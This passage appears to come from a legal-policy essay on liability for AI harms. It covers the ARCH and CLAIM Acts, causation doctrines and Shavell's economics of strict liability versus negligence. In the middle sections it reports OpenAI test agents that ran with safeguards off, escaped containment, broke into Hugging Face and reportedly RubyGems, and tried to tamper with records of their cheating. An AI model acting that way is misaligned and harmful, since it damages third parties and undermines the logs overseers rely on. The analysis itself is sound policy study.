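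Even if a court applied the doctrine, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), vibrations and noise from blasting frightened mother mink into killing their young. The Washington Supreme Court held that the blaster was not strictly liable, because the danger of blasting lies in flying rocks and violent shocks. If a judge called frontier AI abnormally dangerous because it might help someone make a biological weapon, the patient with the missing allergy record might still have to prove negligence. The 2010 Restatement also limits the rule to physical harm. Axios describes an Australian user's agent that allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class and bumped another person from it. In an American court, neither product liability nor this doctrine would probably help the person who was bumped.

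### The ARCH Act

A legislature can avoid the argument over factors by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act does this for the development, training and release of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute published the act in July 2026 as a model for state legislatures.

Tsalidis's text defines a frontier developer as a company that has conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The model must work across at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and must be capable of causing a catastrophe. Parent companies count if they manage the work day to day, but passive investors do not. The 10²⁶ figure is in brackets so that each state can choose its own.

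Liability begins at the catastrophe thresholds described earlier. Illinois SB 3444 has similar thresholds but would use them to shield developers from liability.

| | ARCH Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 100 deaths or serious injuries |
| Injuries | 500 people with substantial injuries or illness | 100 deaths or serious injuries |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | $1 billion |
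| Critical infrastructure | Any significant disruption | No separate trigger |
| Effect once harm passes the threshold | The developer pays without proof of fault | A developer that met the bill's safety-document rules pays only for intentional or reckless harm |

If a model caused 150 deaths, the ARCH Act would not require the victims' families to prove anything about the developer's conduct, but SB 3444 might require them to prove recklessness. If it caused 200 serious injuries and no deaths, SB 3444 could still protect the developer, but the ARCH Act would not apply and the victims would have to rely on existing law.

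Any threshold of this kind produces odd results. An accident with 99 deaths, 499 serious injuries and $900 million of property damage would fall outside the ARCH Act unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act adds together deaths across all of a developer's models over twelve months, so a family's right to compensation without proof of fault could depend on whether someone else died in the same period. The six-year time limit starts when the victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it, which at least gives families time to find out about the other cases.

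Section 4 of the ARCH Act bars developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. California's 2025 statute AB 316 has a similar rule for both developers and users of AI, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*. Neither provision creates liability by itself. Under AB 316, a victim still needs a ground for suing, such as negligence, whereas section 5 of the ARCH Act provides one.

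Section 5 of the bill makes developers liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", but it is less clear which defences they keep. The bill places AI under the common law on abnormally dangerous activities, which in many states allows a smaller award if the victim was careless. A court would probably keep that defence. That would make liability under the bill less absolute than under the space treaty, which reduces compensation only for gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side.

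Under the bill, all frontier developers in the "chain of development", such as one that built a base model and another that trained it further, would be jointly and severally liable. They would divide the cost among themselves according to how much each contributed to the harm.

Under a special clause in the bill, a developer that releases its model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of the release, including harm from models that others derive from it. The bill does not make clear how this clause fits with the general rule, which has no foreseeability requirement or five-year limit. If the clause replaces the general rule, a company that gives up control of its model faces a milder standard than one that keeps it. If the clause only adds to the general rule, the five-year limit may have little effect.

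Section 6 exempts deployers, cloud providers, end users and universities, unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. In the hospital example, the hospital would owe nothing under the Act, though the patient could still sue it for negligence. Developers could not use contracts to make customers reimburse them or to force victims into arbitration. Victims could sue individually or as a class.

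The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when critical infrastructure is involved. Victims' damages have no cap. Tsalidis begins by finding that AI catastrophes could be too large for victims or deployers to absorb or insure against, but the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or otherwise ensure that they can pay for them.

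The Act's geographical reach is also very wide. It would apply if a victim lived in the state, the harm happened there, or the model was available there. Read literally, the last condition would let a Peruvian sue over an accident in Peru in any state that had passed the Act. Developers would probably challenge that condition on constitutional grounds.

### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu describes the draft as meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm.

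The ARCH Act concerns catastrophes and applies whether a model acts on its own or helps a person do harm. The CLAIM Act covers what AI agents do, so it better fits the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face could not use the ARCH Act unless the break-in counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, but it is the kind of third party that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is meant to help. As a federal law, the CLAIM Act would also give victims the same rights in every state, whereas the ARCH Act is a model bill that each state legislature would have to pass separately.

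### Innovation, small firms and open weights

Critics worry that strict liability would slow useful work. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules. He argued that differing state liability laws would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, and that existing tort law was a poor fit while norms for AI were still developing. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium risked leaving a regulatory vacuum.

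The lack of developed norms of care is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability. A jury needs to know what careful developers do before it can decide whether one was careless, but it doesn't need to know this to decide whether an agent destroyed a hospital's records. Frazier's concern about differing state laws is stronger. If fifty states passed fifty versions of the ARCH Act, with different computing thresholds and definitions of catastrophe, a developer would have to plan for the strictest.

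A small company's liability risk depends on the bill. The ARCH Act covers only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which few startups can afford. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that the Act would protect small firms, among others, because frontier developers now use contracts to shift liability to customers who can do little to test or fix the model. Developers might still pass on some of the cost through higher prices.

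The AI LEAD Act could apply to a two-person company that sells scheduling software, and the European directive has no general exemption for small firms. The directive does let a small software company agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement if the small company's component is defective. The injured person can still sue either company.

Models with open weights are the hardest case for liability without fault. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer monitor the model, update every copy or withdraw it, and other people can remove its safeguards. Liability for what strangers do with the model could persuade companies to stop publishing weights, which would deprive researchers and small firms of free models they rely on. Supporters of liability answer that the developer knew these risks when it chose to publish. They can also point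 out that a victim may be unable to recover damages from anyone else if the person who removed the safeguards is anonymous or has no money.

That answer is persuasive for a company that releases a frontier model as part of its business, but less so for volunteers who share a small one. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for defects. The ARCH Act reaches a similar result through its computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That threshold will become a poorer guide to danger as training methods improve, because a model trained below it may eventually cause the same catastrophe.

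## Tracing a harm to a model and its makers

Under absolute liability, a victim does not have to prove fault but still has to prove causation. Peru would have to show that the debris on the farm came from a particular satellite, and someone harmed by an AI agent similarly has to show which agent caused the harm.

The victim must identify the system that acted, ruling out other models and human intruders. She must also find out who was running it, since a developer, a hospital and a thief with a stolen password can all run the same model. Then she must prove factual cause (without the system's action, the harm would not have happened) and legal cause (the action and the harm are linked closely enough to justify liability). Suppose a hospital's AI agent deletes the hospital's records, and a surgeon whose operations are cancelled as a result drives to the beach and crashes. The agent is a factual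 cause of the crash, but a court would not treat it as a legal cause.

Strict liability makes factual cause easier to prove because it changes the hypothetical the court considers. In a negligence case, the court imagines that the developer had taken the missing precaution, so the hospital's patient has to show that a test nobody ran would have saved her record. Under strict liability for an activity, the court imagines that the agent had not acted at all, in which case her record would clearly still exist. Product liability falls in between because the court imagines the product without the defect.

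### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in and that it had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the test. Until the day before, nobody outside OpenAI had known whose agents they were.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. A later incident report by OpenAI puts the agents' first internet access on 8 July and the break-in between 11 and 13 July.

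Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had logged more than 17,000 events, determined that an autonomous agent was responsible and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

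An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to agents in the hacking test. The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. By the time the staff contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* counts roughly ten days between the agents' escape and this discovery.

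### What Hugging Face would have to prove

OpenAI's admission establishes which system acted and who ran it. Two models took part, but a court would not need to separate their contributions because both were OpenAI's.

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would still have to connect its losses to something OpenAI did wrong. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, points to the decision to disable safeguards and run the models in an environment that did not contain them. OpenAI's own tests after the incident provide evidence that this made a difference. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the setup and instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that those safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the original test, which was to measure what the models could do without them.

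OpenAI's response to earlier warnings may be harder to defend. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test but advised that the run could continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to shut down a compromised internal service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet. If OpenAI had kept the tests suspended, the July break-in would almost certainly not have happened. The company concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

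Legal cause should be straightforward, since the risk of an attack on an outsider is what makes containment necessary in a hacking test. OpenAI might instead try to share the blame. Cameron notes in *The five-day gap* that three organisations controlled parts of the boundary that failed: OpenAI, the supplier of a software component it used, and Hugging Face. The agents also used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unprotected. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, so Hugging Face could collect all of those losses except its own share from OpenAI, which would then have to pursue the others.

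A strict liability statute covering this kind of loss would remove most of these disputes. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the response cost, but nobody would have to examine the June alert. Existing strict liability rules probably don't cover this loss, because OpenAI was not selling the models it tested and Hugging Face suffered no physical harm. The ARCH Act's only plausible trigger is a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. That would be hard to show because Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

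### Legal action since July

By the end of September 2026, Hugging Face did not appear to have sued OpenAI or announced a settlement, and no prosecutor had announced charges. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malicious intent would make it difficult to prosecute OpenAI under hacking laws that require intent, but it would not be a defence to negligence.

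Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the advocacy group that sued OpenAI on 29 September, is trying to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI staff caused the access knowingly or through "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to respond to the hack. Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group is not seeking damages, so the case may never produce a ruling on what a victim can recover.

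State officials have more power to get evidence. On 3 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The attorneys general could make these demands only because they knew which company to ask.

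### If OpenAI had not come forward

Cameron reports that Delangue suspected a frontier lab because the attack was so sophisticated, and Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server. American claimants can sue an unnamed defendant and then subpoena internet companies for account details, so Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI. But an intruder can plant a misleading server name, and a hosting company's records show who rented a machine, not which model ran on it. The standard of liability would have made no difference until Hugging Face could identify a defendant.

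RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, went much longer without an answer. It suspended new registrations in May 2026 during an attack involving hundreds of malicious packages, but outside researchers didn't publicly connect the attack to OpenAI agents until September. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises their evidence: many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, the code looked machine-written, and the agents' methods resembled those in another incident that OpenAI had confirmed. Willison finds the similar methods most convincing, and they are better evidence than the "oai" labels, which anyone could have added. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) says that OpenAI was investigating the report by mid-September. A court might accept this evidence as enough to begin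 discovery, but probably not as proof of the whole case.

The later disclosures about government websites show the same problem. On 25 September, OpenAI said its agents had used public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and taken data from the Census Bureau. It said it had found no sign of a compromise at the Commission. That day, the research lab Transluce said agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and several states, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

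### Blaming the AI

A defendant whose system clearly caused the harm may still argue that the system, not the company, was responsible. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

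Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. Moffatt, the customer who brought the claim, won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

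The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the ruling was based on fault rather than strict liability. It does not bind other courts. Tracing the mistake was unusually easy, since Moffatt had a screenshot and nobody doubted that the chatbot was Air Canada's.

The suit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on AB 316, the California statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted alone but lets them dispute causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could therefore still argue that the agents in a particular attack were not its own.

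### Rules for incomplete proof

Courts already have ways to help victims who cannot prove every step of their case. Joint and several liability helps when several known defendants contributed to one loss, because the victim does not have to work out each defendant's share.

A presumption of causation is useful when the victim has narrowed down who could have caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one pellet hit a companion in the eye. The companion could not prove who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

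Market-share liability deals with a larger group of suspects. About 200 companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later. By then it was often impossible to find out which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took.

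#### A criminal user

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to lock a hospital's files for ransom, then disappears. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's account records may be the only link between the attack and a particular model.

A developer can still be liable when someone uses its model to commit a crime. Courts can treat a defendant's carelessness as a legal cause of someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Factual cause is harder to prove, because the developer can argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead. If courts accepted that argument, every developer could escape liability by pointing to another, so a strict liability statute should exclude it.

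A presumption of causation would require the developer to prove that its model made no difference. Joint and several liability would let the hospital collect the full amount from the developer, whose right to recover from the criminal would be worth little. In states that limit each defendant's liability to its own share, a jury might assign most of the blame to the criminal and leave the hospital with most of the loss. Market-share liability would not apply if the records identify the model.

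#### A modified open-weight model

If the criminal instead downloads an open-weight model and trains it further to remove its safeguards, the developer has no account records. Investigators might find the model's files on a seized computer. If they don't, they could try to identify the model from its output, but this is unreliable because developers often train models on text from other models.

Once investigators identify the original model, however, factual cause may be easier to examine than it would be for a private model. Experts can run the original and modified versions on the same task to see whether the original already had the dangerous ability. A presumption that the original model contributed would therefore be fair to its developer, who could rebut it with such an experiment. Joint and several liability would still make the developer pay all the damages if whoever modified the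 model had no money or remained anonymous.

Market-share liability works badly for open-weight models because they have different abilities and safeguards, and nobody knows how many copies are in use. The DES companies all used the same formula, so their market shares were a reasonable guide to how much harm each had caused.

#### Agents from several companies

A hospital's scheduling agent, a pharmacy's ordering agent and an insurer's approval agent might exchange messages and together cancel a patient's treatment. Suppose her loss is $1 million, a jury assigns the companies responsible for these agents 50%, 30% and 20% of the fault, respectively, and the company responsible for the insurer's agent is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient receives the full $1 million because the two solvent companies cover the bankrupt company's $200,000 share. If each company owes only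 its own share, she receives $800,000.

Each company may also argue that the other two agents would have cancelled the treatment anyway. Courts have faced a similar argument in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either could have destroyed alone. Many courts treat both fires as causes, because otherwise the owner would recover nothing. The same reasoning should apply to agents.

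If only one agent was responsible and nobody can tell which, a presumption against all three companies would give them a reason to produce their logs. The presumption would be harsher than in *Summers*, where both hunters were careless, because under strict liability two careful companies might have to pay for an accident they did not cause. Dividing the loss by market share would be worse, because a company with most of the market would pay most of the damages even if its agents were the safest.

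#### Small risks to many people

Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose hospitals normally make 100 serious prescribing errors a year, and the number rises after they adopt an AI agent, though nothing else has changed. Each error costs a patient $50,000, and no record shows which errors the agent caused.

The chance that the agent caused any particular error is the number of extra errors divided by the total. Courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not, so claimants who rely only on these statistics must show a chance above 50%. For that, the agent must have more than doubled the error rate.

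| Errors with the agent | Extra errors | Chance the agent caused a given error | Harm the agent caused | Developer pays under the ordinary rule | Developer pays in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 40 | 29% | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| 250 | 150 | 60% | $7.5 million | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |

With 140 errors, the ordinary rule lets the developer escape liability for 40 injuries. With 250, the developer pays every patient, including 100 who would have suffered errors anyway. A presumption of causation would make the developer pay every patient in both rows, unless it could rebut the presumption. Proportional payment applies the idea behind market-share liability to uncertainty about the cause instead of the manufacturer. The developer pays the right total, but each injured patient recovers only part of her loss. Joint and several liability does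 not solve this problem, because it is unknown whether the agent caused the error at all.

If each victim loses only a few dollars, the cost of suing may be a bigger obstacle than proof. A class action or a claim by a state attorney general can combine the losses, if someone notices them.

### Which records help

The most useful logs record what an agent did, which model and account it used, what permissions it had and whether a person approved each step. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check that they can distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. That distinction would settle the version of the hospital case in which either an agent or a technician might have deleted the archive. Victims need logs too, since the match with OpenAI relied partly on Hugging Face's own records.

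OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their cheating, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to rewrite their recorded actions affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. Companies can reduce the risk of tampering by storing logs where agents cannot change them.

An agent identifier would be a verifiable label on an agent's requests that names the company responsible for the agent. A website could record the label or refuse agents without one. This would help trace harm done by ordinary commercial agents, but a criminal could remove the label, and an agent that escaped from a test might never have had one.

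Incident reports help only if they reach the victim. California's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to a state emergency office, but exempts those reports from public-records requests. A duty to directly notify anyone whose systems an agent has entered would have helped RubyGems more.

American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. This duty may arise too late if the company routinely deletes logs after a month and nobody suspects its AI agents until the fourth month. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A fixed retention period, like the six years in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, would avoid arguments about intent.

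### Strict liability and silence

Under negligence, a careful developer has a reason to keep detailed records, because they may show that it did nothing wrong. Strict liability removes that benefit. A log of an agent's actions can still show that somebody else's system caused the harm, but if the developer's own agent caused it, the log mainly helps the claimant.

Suppose an agent causes $10 million of damage, and the victim has a 20% chance of tracing it without the developer's help. Under strict liability, a developer that comes forward pays $10 million, while one that stays silent expects to pay $2 million. Under negligence, if a court would find fault 40% of the time, the developer expects to pay $4 million if it comes forward and $800,000 if it stays silent. Silence therefore saves it $3.2 million under negligence and $8 million under strict liability. Disclosure would be cheaper only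 if a developer caught hiding the harm had to pay more than $50 million in total, five times the damage.

These figures leave out reputation, criminal penalties and the chance that an employee will reveal the secret. Strict liability also gives companies less reason to avoid recording safety concerns. In a negligence case, a memo predicting the accident may be the claimant's best evidence, so lawyers may discourage staff from writing one. Under strict liability, the memo matters much less unless the claimant seeks punitive damages. Legislators who adopt strict liability therefore need to worry most about logs of what agents did, and less about whether companies will write down their concerns.

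### Why debris is easier to trace

Canada could identify Cosmos 954 from American tracking and pieces of the satellite, without depending on the Soviet Union. In other cases, a victim's government can also consult the registers of space objects.

An AI agent leaves copies of data rather than wreckage. These copies are often spread across several companies' computers, and some of those companies may delete them. Thousands of customers can run the same model at once, and no public register shows who is running which agent. Agent identifiers and compulsory logs could provide some of the information that tracking and registration provide for space objects, but they depend much more on the cooperation of the company that may have to pay damages.

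Small orbital debris is a closer comparison. A fragment too small to track can disable a satellite, and the owner may never learn which country launched it. The Liability Convention has no fund for such losses, so the owner or its insurer bears them.

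## How the liability rule changes spending on safety

A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. How strong that reason is depends on the liability rule and on how much money the developer has to lose. Two articles by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, provide the standard analysis. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) deals with defendants that can pay whatever they owe, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) deals with those that cannot.

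In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident causes a loss of L. The best level of care for society makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × L

Here x is the cost of care and p(x) × L is the expected harm. The company minimises x plus the damages it expects to pay. A liability rule works well if the same level of care also minimises x + p(x) × L. The Hand formula applies similar reasoning to one precaution at a time.

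Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a $2 billion accident, with all the harm falling on strangers. The developer has three options.

| Yearly spending on safety | Chance of an accident that year | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $80 million | $80 million |
| $10 million | 2% | $40 million | $50 million |
| $30 million | 1.5% | $30 million | $60 million |

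Spending $10 million is best. It prevents $40 million of expected harm, while another $20 million would prevent only $10 million more.

### The same care under both rules

If the developer can pay in full, victims can always prove their case and courts make no mistakes, the developer pays for every accident under strict liability. Its costs are then the same as society's, so it spends $10 million on safety.

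Suppose that under negligence, courts set due care at $10 million. A developer that spends this much owes no damages, so its total cost is $10 million. If it spends nothing, it expects to pay $80 million. If it spends $30 million, it only adds $20 million to its total cost. It therefore spends $10 million under this rule too.

In this model, strict liability doesn't make the developer more careful than negligence does, because negligence already gives it enough reason to take due care. After the developer has spent the $10 million, a 2% chance of an accident remains, which amounts to $40 million of expected harm. Strict liability shifts that harm to the developer from the strangers who would bear it under negligence.

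### Whether to release the model

Who bears the remaining harm affects how much of a risky activity people carry on (the activity level). Suppose the release would earn the developer $35 million a year before safety spending and damages, and nobody else would benefit. Even the safest sensible release would cost society $50 million a year, so society would lose $15 million a year.

Under negligence, the developer earns $35 million, spends $10 million on safety and keeps $25 million, so it releases the model. It doesn't release the model under strict liability because it would lose $15 million.

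In Shavell's example, a careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes nothing under negligence, so drivers have no reason to consider pedestrians when deciding how much to drive. Some will go out on a whim even though the trip puts other people at risk. If the drivers run taxis, their fares don't include the pedestrians' losses, so the fares are too low and people take too many rides. Similarly, an AI developer that owes nothing for unavoidable accidents can charge too little for its agents, and customers will use them for tasks that aren't worth the danger to strangers.

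The argument is weaker when the victims are customers. If diners know the risk of food poisoning at a careful restaurant, they take it into account and eat out the right amount, so negligence works as well as strict liability. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often under negligence, but strict liability corrects this because the restaurant's prices then include the cost of compensating people who are poisoned. Businesses that give AI agents access to their databases probably tend to underestimate the risk when a model is new and know it better after the model has been in use for a while.

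Strict liability also has a drawback when victims could have helped prevent the accident. If the developer pays for every deleted archive unless the hospital was careless, hospitals will keep backups but have little reason to limit how many systems they connect to an agent. Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the amount of harm can get both sides' activity levels right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. When the victims are strangers, the developer's activity clearly matters more, since strangers can do very little to avoid somebody else's agent. Absolute liability makes sense only if victims' precautions matter even less.

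### When the developer cannot pay

Now suppose the developer has assets of only $300 million, and that it pays for safety out of its yearly budget, not out of those assets. An accident can't cost it more than $300 million, even if the harm is $2 billion. Its expected costs in each situation are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Strict liability, can pay in full | Negligence, can pay in full | Strict liability, $300 million of assets | Negligence, $300 million of assets |
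|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 34.5 | 30 |

Under strict liability, the developer now spends nothing on safety, because spending $10 million would only halve its chance of losing $300 million, saving it $6 million on average. Under negligence, the same spending would free it from all liability, saving it $12 million on average, so it still spends the $10 million.

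To find how rich the developer must be before it takes care, let A be its assets in millions of dollars. Under strict liability, it spends $10 million if

0.04A > 10 + 0.02A

which means assets above $500 million. Under negligence, the condition is

0.04A > 10

so assets of $250 million are enough. Shavell proves a general version of this result. Under negligence, companies start to take proper care at a level of assets below the loss they might cause, and at which strict liability would still leave them taking too little.

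Limited assets also affect whether a developer releases a system. Shavell (2005) finds that people engage in risky activities too often when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. In the example, a developer that takes care under strict liability earns $25 million minus 2% of its assets, so it cancels the release only if it has more than $1.25 billion in assets.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
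|---|---|---|
| Below $250 million | Releases, spends nothing | Releases, spends nothing |
| $250 million to $500 million | Releases, spends nothing | Releases, spends $10 million |
| $500 million to $1.25 billion | Releases, spends $10 million | Releases, spends $10 million |
| Above $1.25 billion | Does not release | Releases, spends $10 million |

Society loses $45 million a year from a release without safety spending and $15 million from one with it. Strict liability is therefore the worse rule for a developer with $300 million, at least for deterrence. It is the better rule only for a developer with more than $1.25 billion.

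These thresholds depend on how the developer pays for safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the economist T. Randolph Beard's argument that spending on safety is cheaper for a company facing bankruptcy, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims. If the developer in the example pays for safety out of its assets, the strict liability threshold falls from $500 million to $490 million, a small drop because accidents are rare.

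Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also examined whether real developers could pay. He assumed a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, so they could have paid. Several startups probably couldn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have refused after an accident that large.

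The largest developers are therefore unlikely to be judgment-proof for a $2 billion accident, but they would be for a large enough catastrophe. If every dollar figure in the example were a thousand times larger, a company with $300 billion that could cause $2 trillion of harm would have the same incentives as before. Under strict liability, it would not spend $10 billion to halve the risk, but it would spend $10 million, because even a judgment-proof company benefits from a precaution that is cheap compared with what it stands to lose.

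### If a state pays instead

Suppose a government compensates the victims and has no right to recover the money from the developer. The victims receive the full $2 billion, but the developer expects to pay no damages whatever it does. Its only cost is safety spending, so it spends nothing and releases the model, even if it has enough money to pay for the accident itself, and society loses $45 million a year.

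If the government can recover what it pays, the figures for strict liability apply again. Trout points out that governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue an important industry or its victims. A developer that expects a rescue may therefore discount its liability even if no law makes the state responsible.

### Errors and missing proof

Courts make mistakes, and different mistakes matter under each rule. Under negligence, a court might wrongly set due care at $30 million. The developer would spend that much to avoid liability, which would cost society $10 million more than necessary. If courts never recognised a duty to take these precautions, the developer would spend nothing on them.

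Strict liability avoids this question, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that this makes it easier for courts to apply. Courts still have to value the harm, but only large errors would change how much the developer in the example spends on safety. It spends $10 million as long as it expects damages between $500 million and $4 billion for the $2 billion accident. A smaller error could change its decision to release, because the harmful release would become profitable if courts awarded less than $1.25 billion.

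Missing evidence weakens both negligence and strict liability, but it weakens negligence more. Suppose victims can trace the accident to the developer 40% of the time, and can prove carelessness in 30% of those cases. A careless developer then pays for only 12% of accidents under negligence. Its expected damages are $9.6 million, so it saves money by skipping the $10 million of safety work. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $32 million in damages if it skips the safety work, and $26 million in safety costs and damages if it does the work. It therefore does the work, but it also releases the model, because the release earns $35 million.

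### What the developer knows

Courts can only require precautions they know about. Suppose the developer's engineers think of a new method that costs $15 million in total and cuts the chance of an accident to 0.5%. The cost to society would fall from $50 million to $25 million. Under negligence, the developer has no reason to use the method, because the usual $10 million of safety work already protects it from liability. Under strict liability, the method saves the developer $25 million and turns the release from a loss of $15 million into a profit of $10 million. Strict liability therefore encourages a safer product in this case, although critics accuse it of slowing innovation.

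Weil relies heavily on the argument that negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones. This may be the best economic argument for strict liability in a field where nobody yet knows how to make powerful systems reliably safe.

The argument assumes that developers judge their risks accurately. If the developer in this example thinks the true probabilities are a tenth of the figures above, it expects to lose only $8 million from taking no care and spends nothing on safety under either rule. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly may be those that most underestimate the danger. On AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil agreed that liability alone would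 do little to restrain a company whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk. He would add compulsory insurance, so that the company would also have to convince a more cautious insurer.

### Competition between developers

Safety work can also delay a release, and the first company to market may keep the customers it wins. Suppose the delay loses the developer $50 million in business. Under strict liability, taking care now costs it $100 million: $10 million for the work, $50 million for the delay and $40 million in expected damages. Taking no care costs $80 million, so the developer skips the work. Under negligence, a careful developer owes no damages, so taking care costs $60 million. That is still less than $80 million, so the developer does the work.

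Under strict liability, the developer takes care only if the delay costs it less than $30 million. Under negligence, the threshold is $70 million. Most of the lost business goes to a rival, so the delay costs society much less than it costs the developer. The calculation assumes that courts ignore the delay when they define due care. If they accepted a race for customers as an excuse, negligence would lose its advantage over strict liability.

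Trout thinks that pressures like these distort safety decisions at large AI companies at least as much as limited assets do. Safety research has high upfront costs, and competitors can often copy the results. A company may therefore pay for the $15 million method above while its rivals share the benefit. He also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are.

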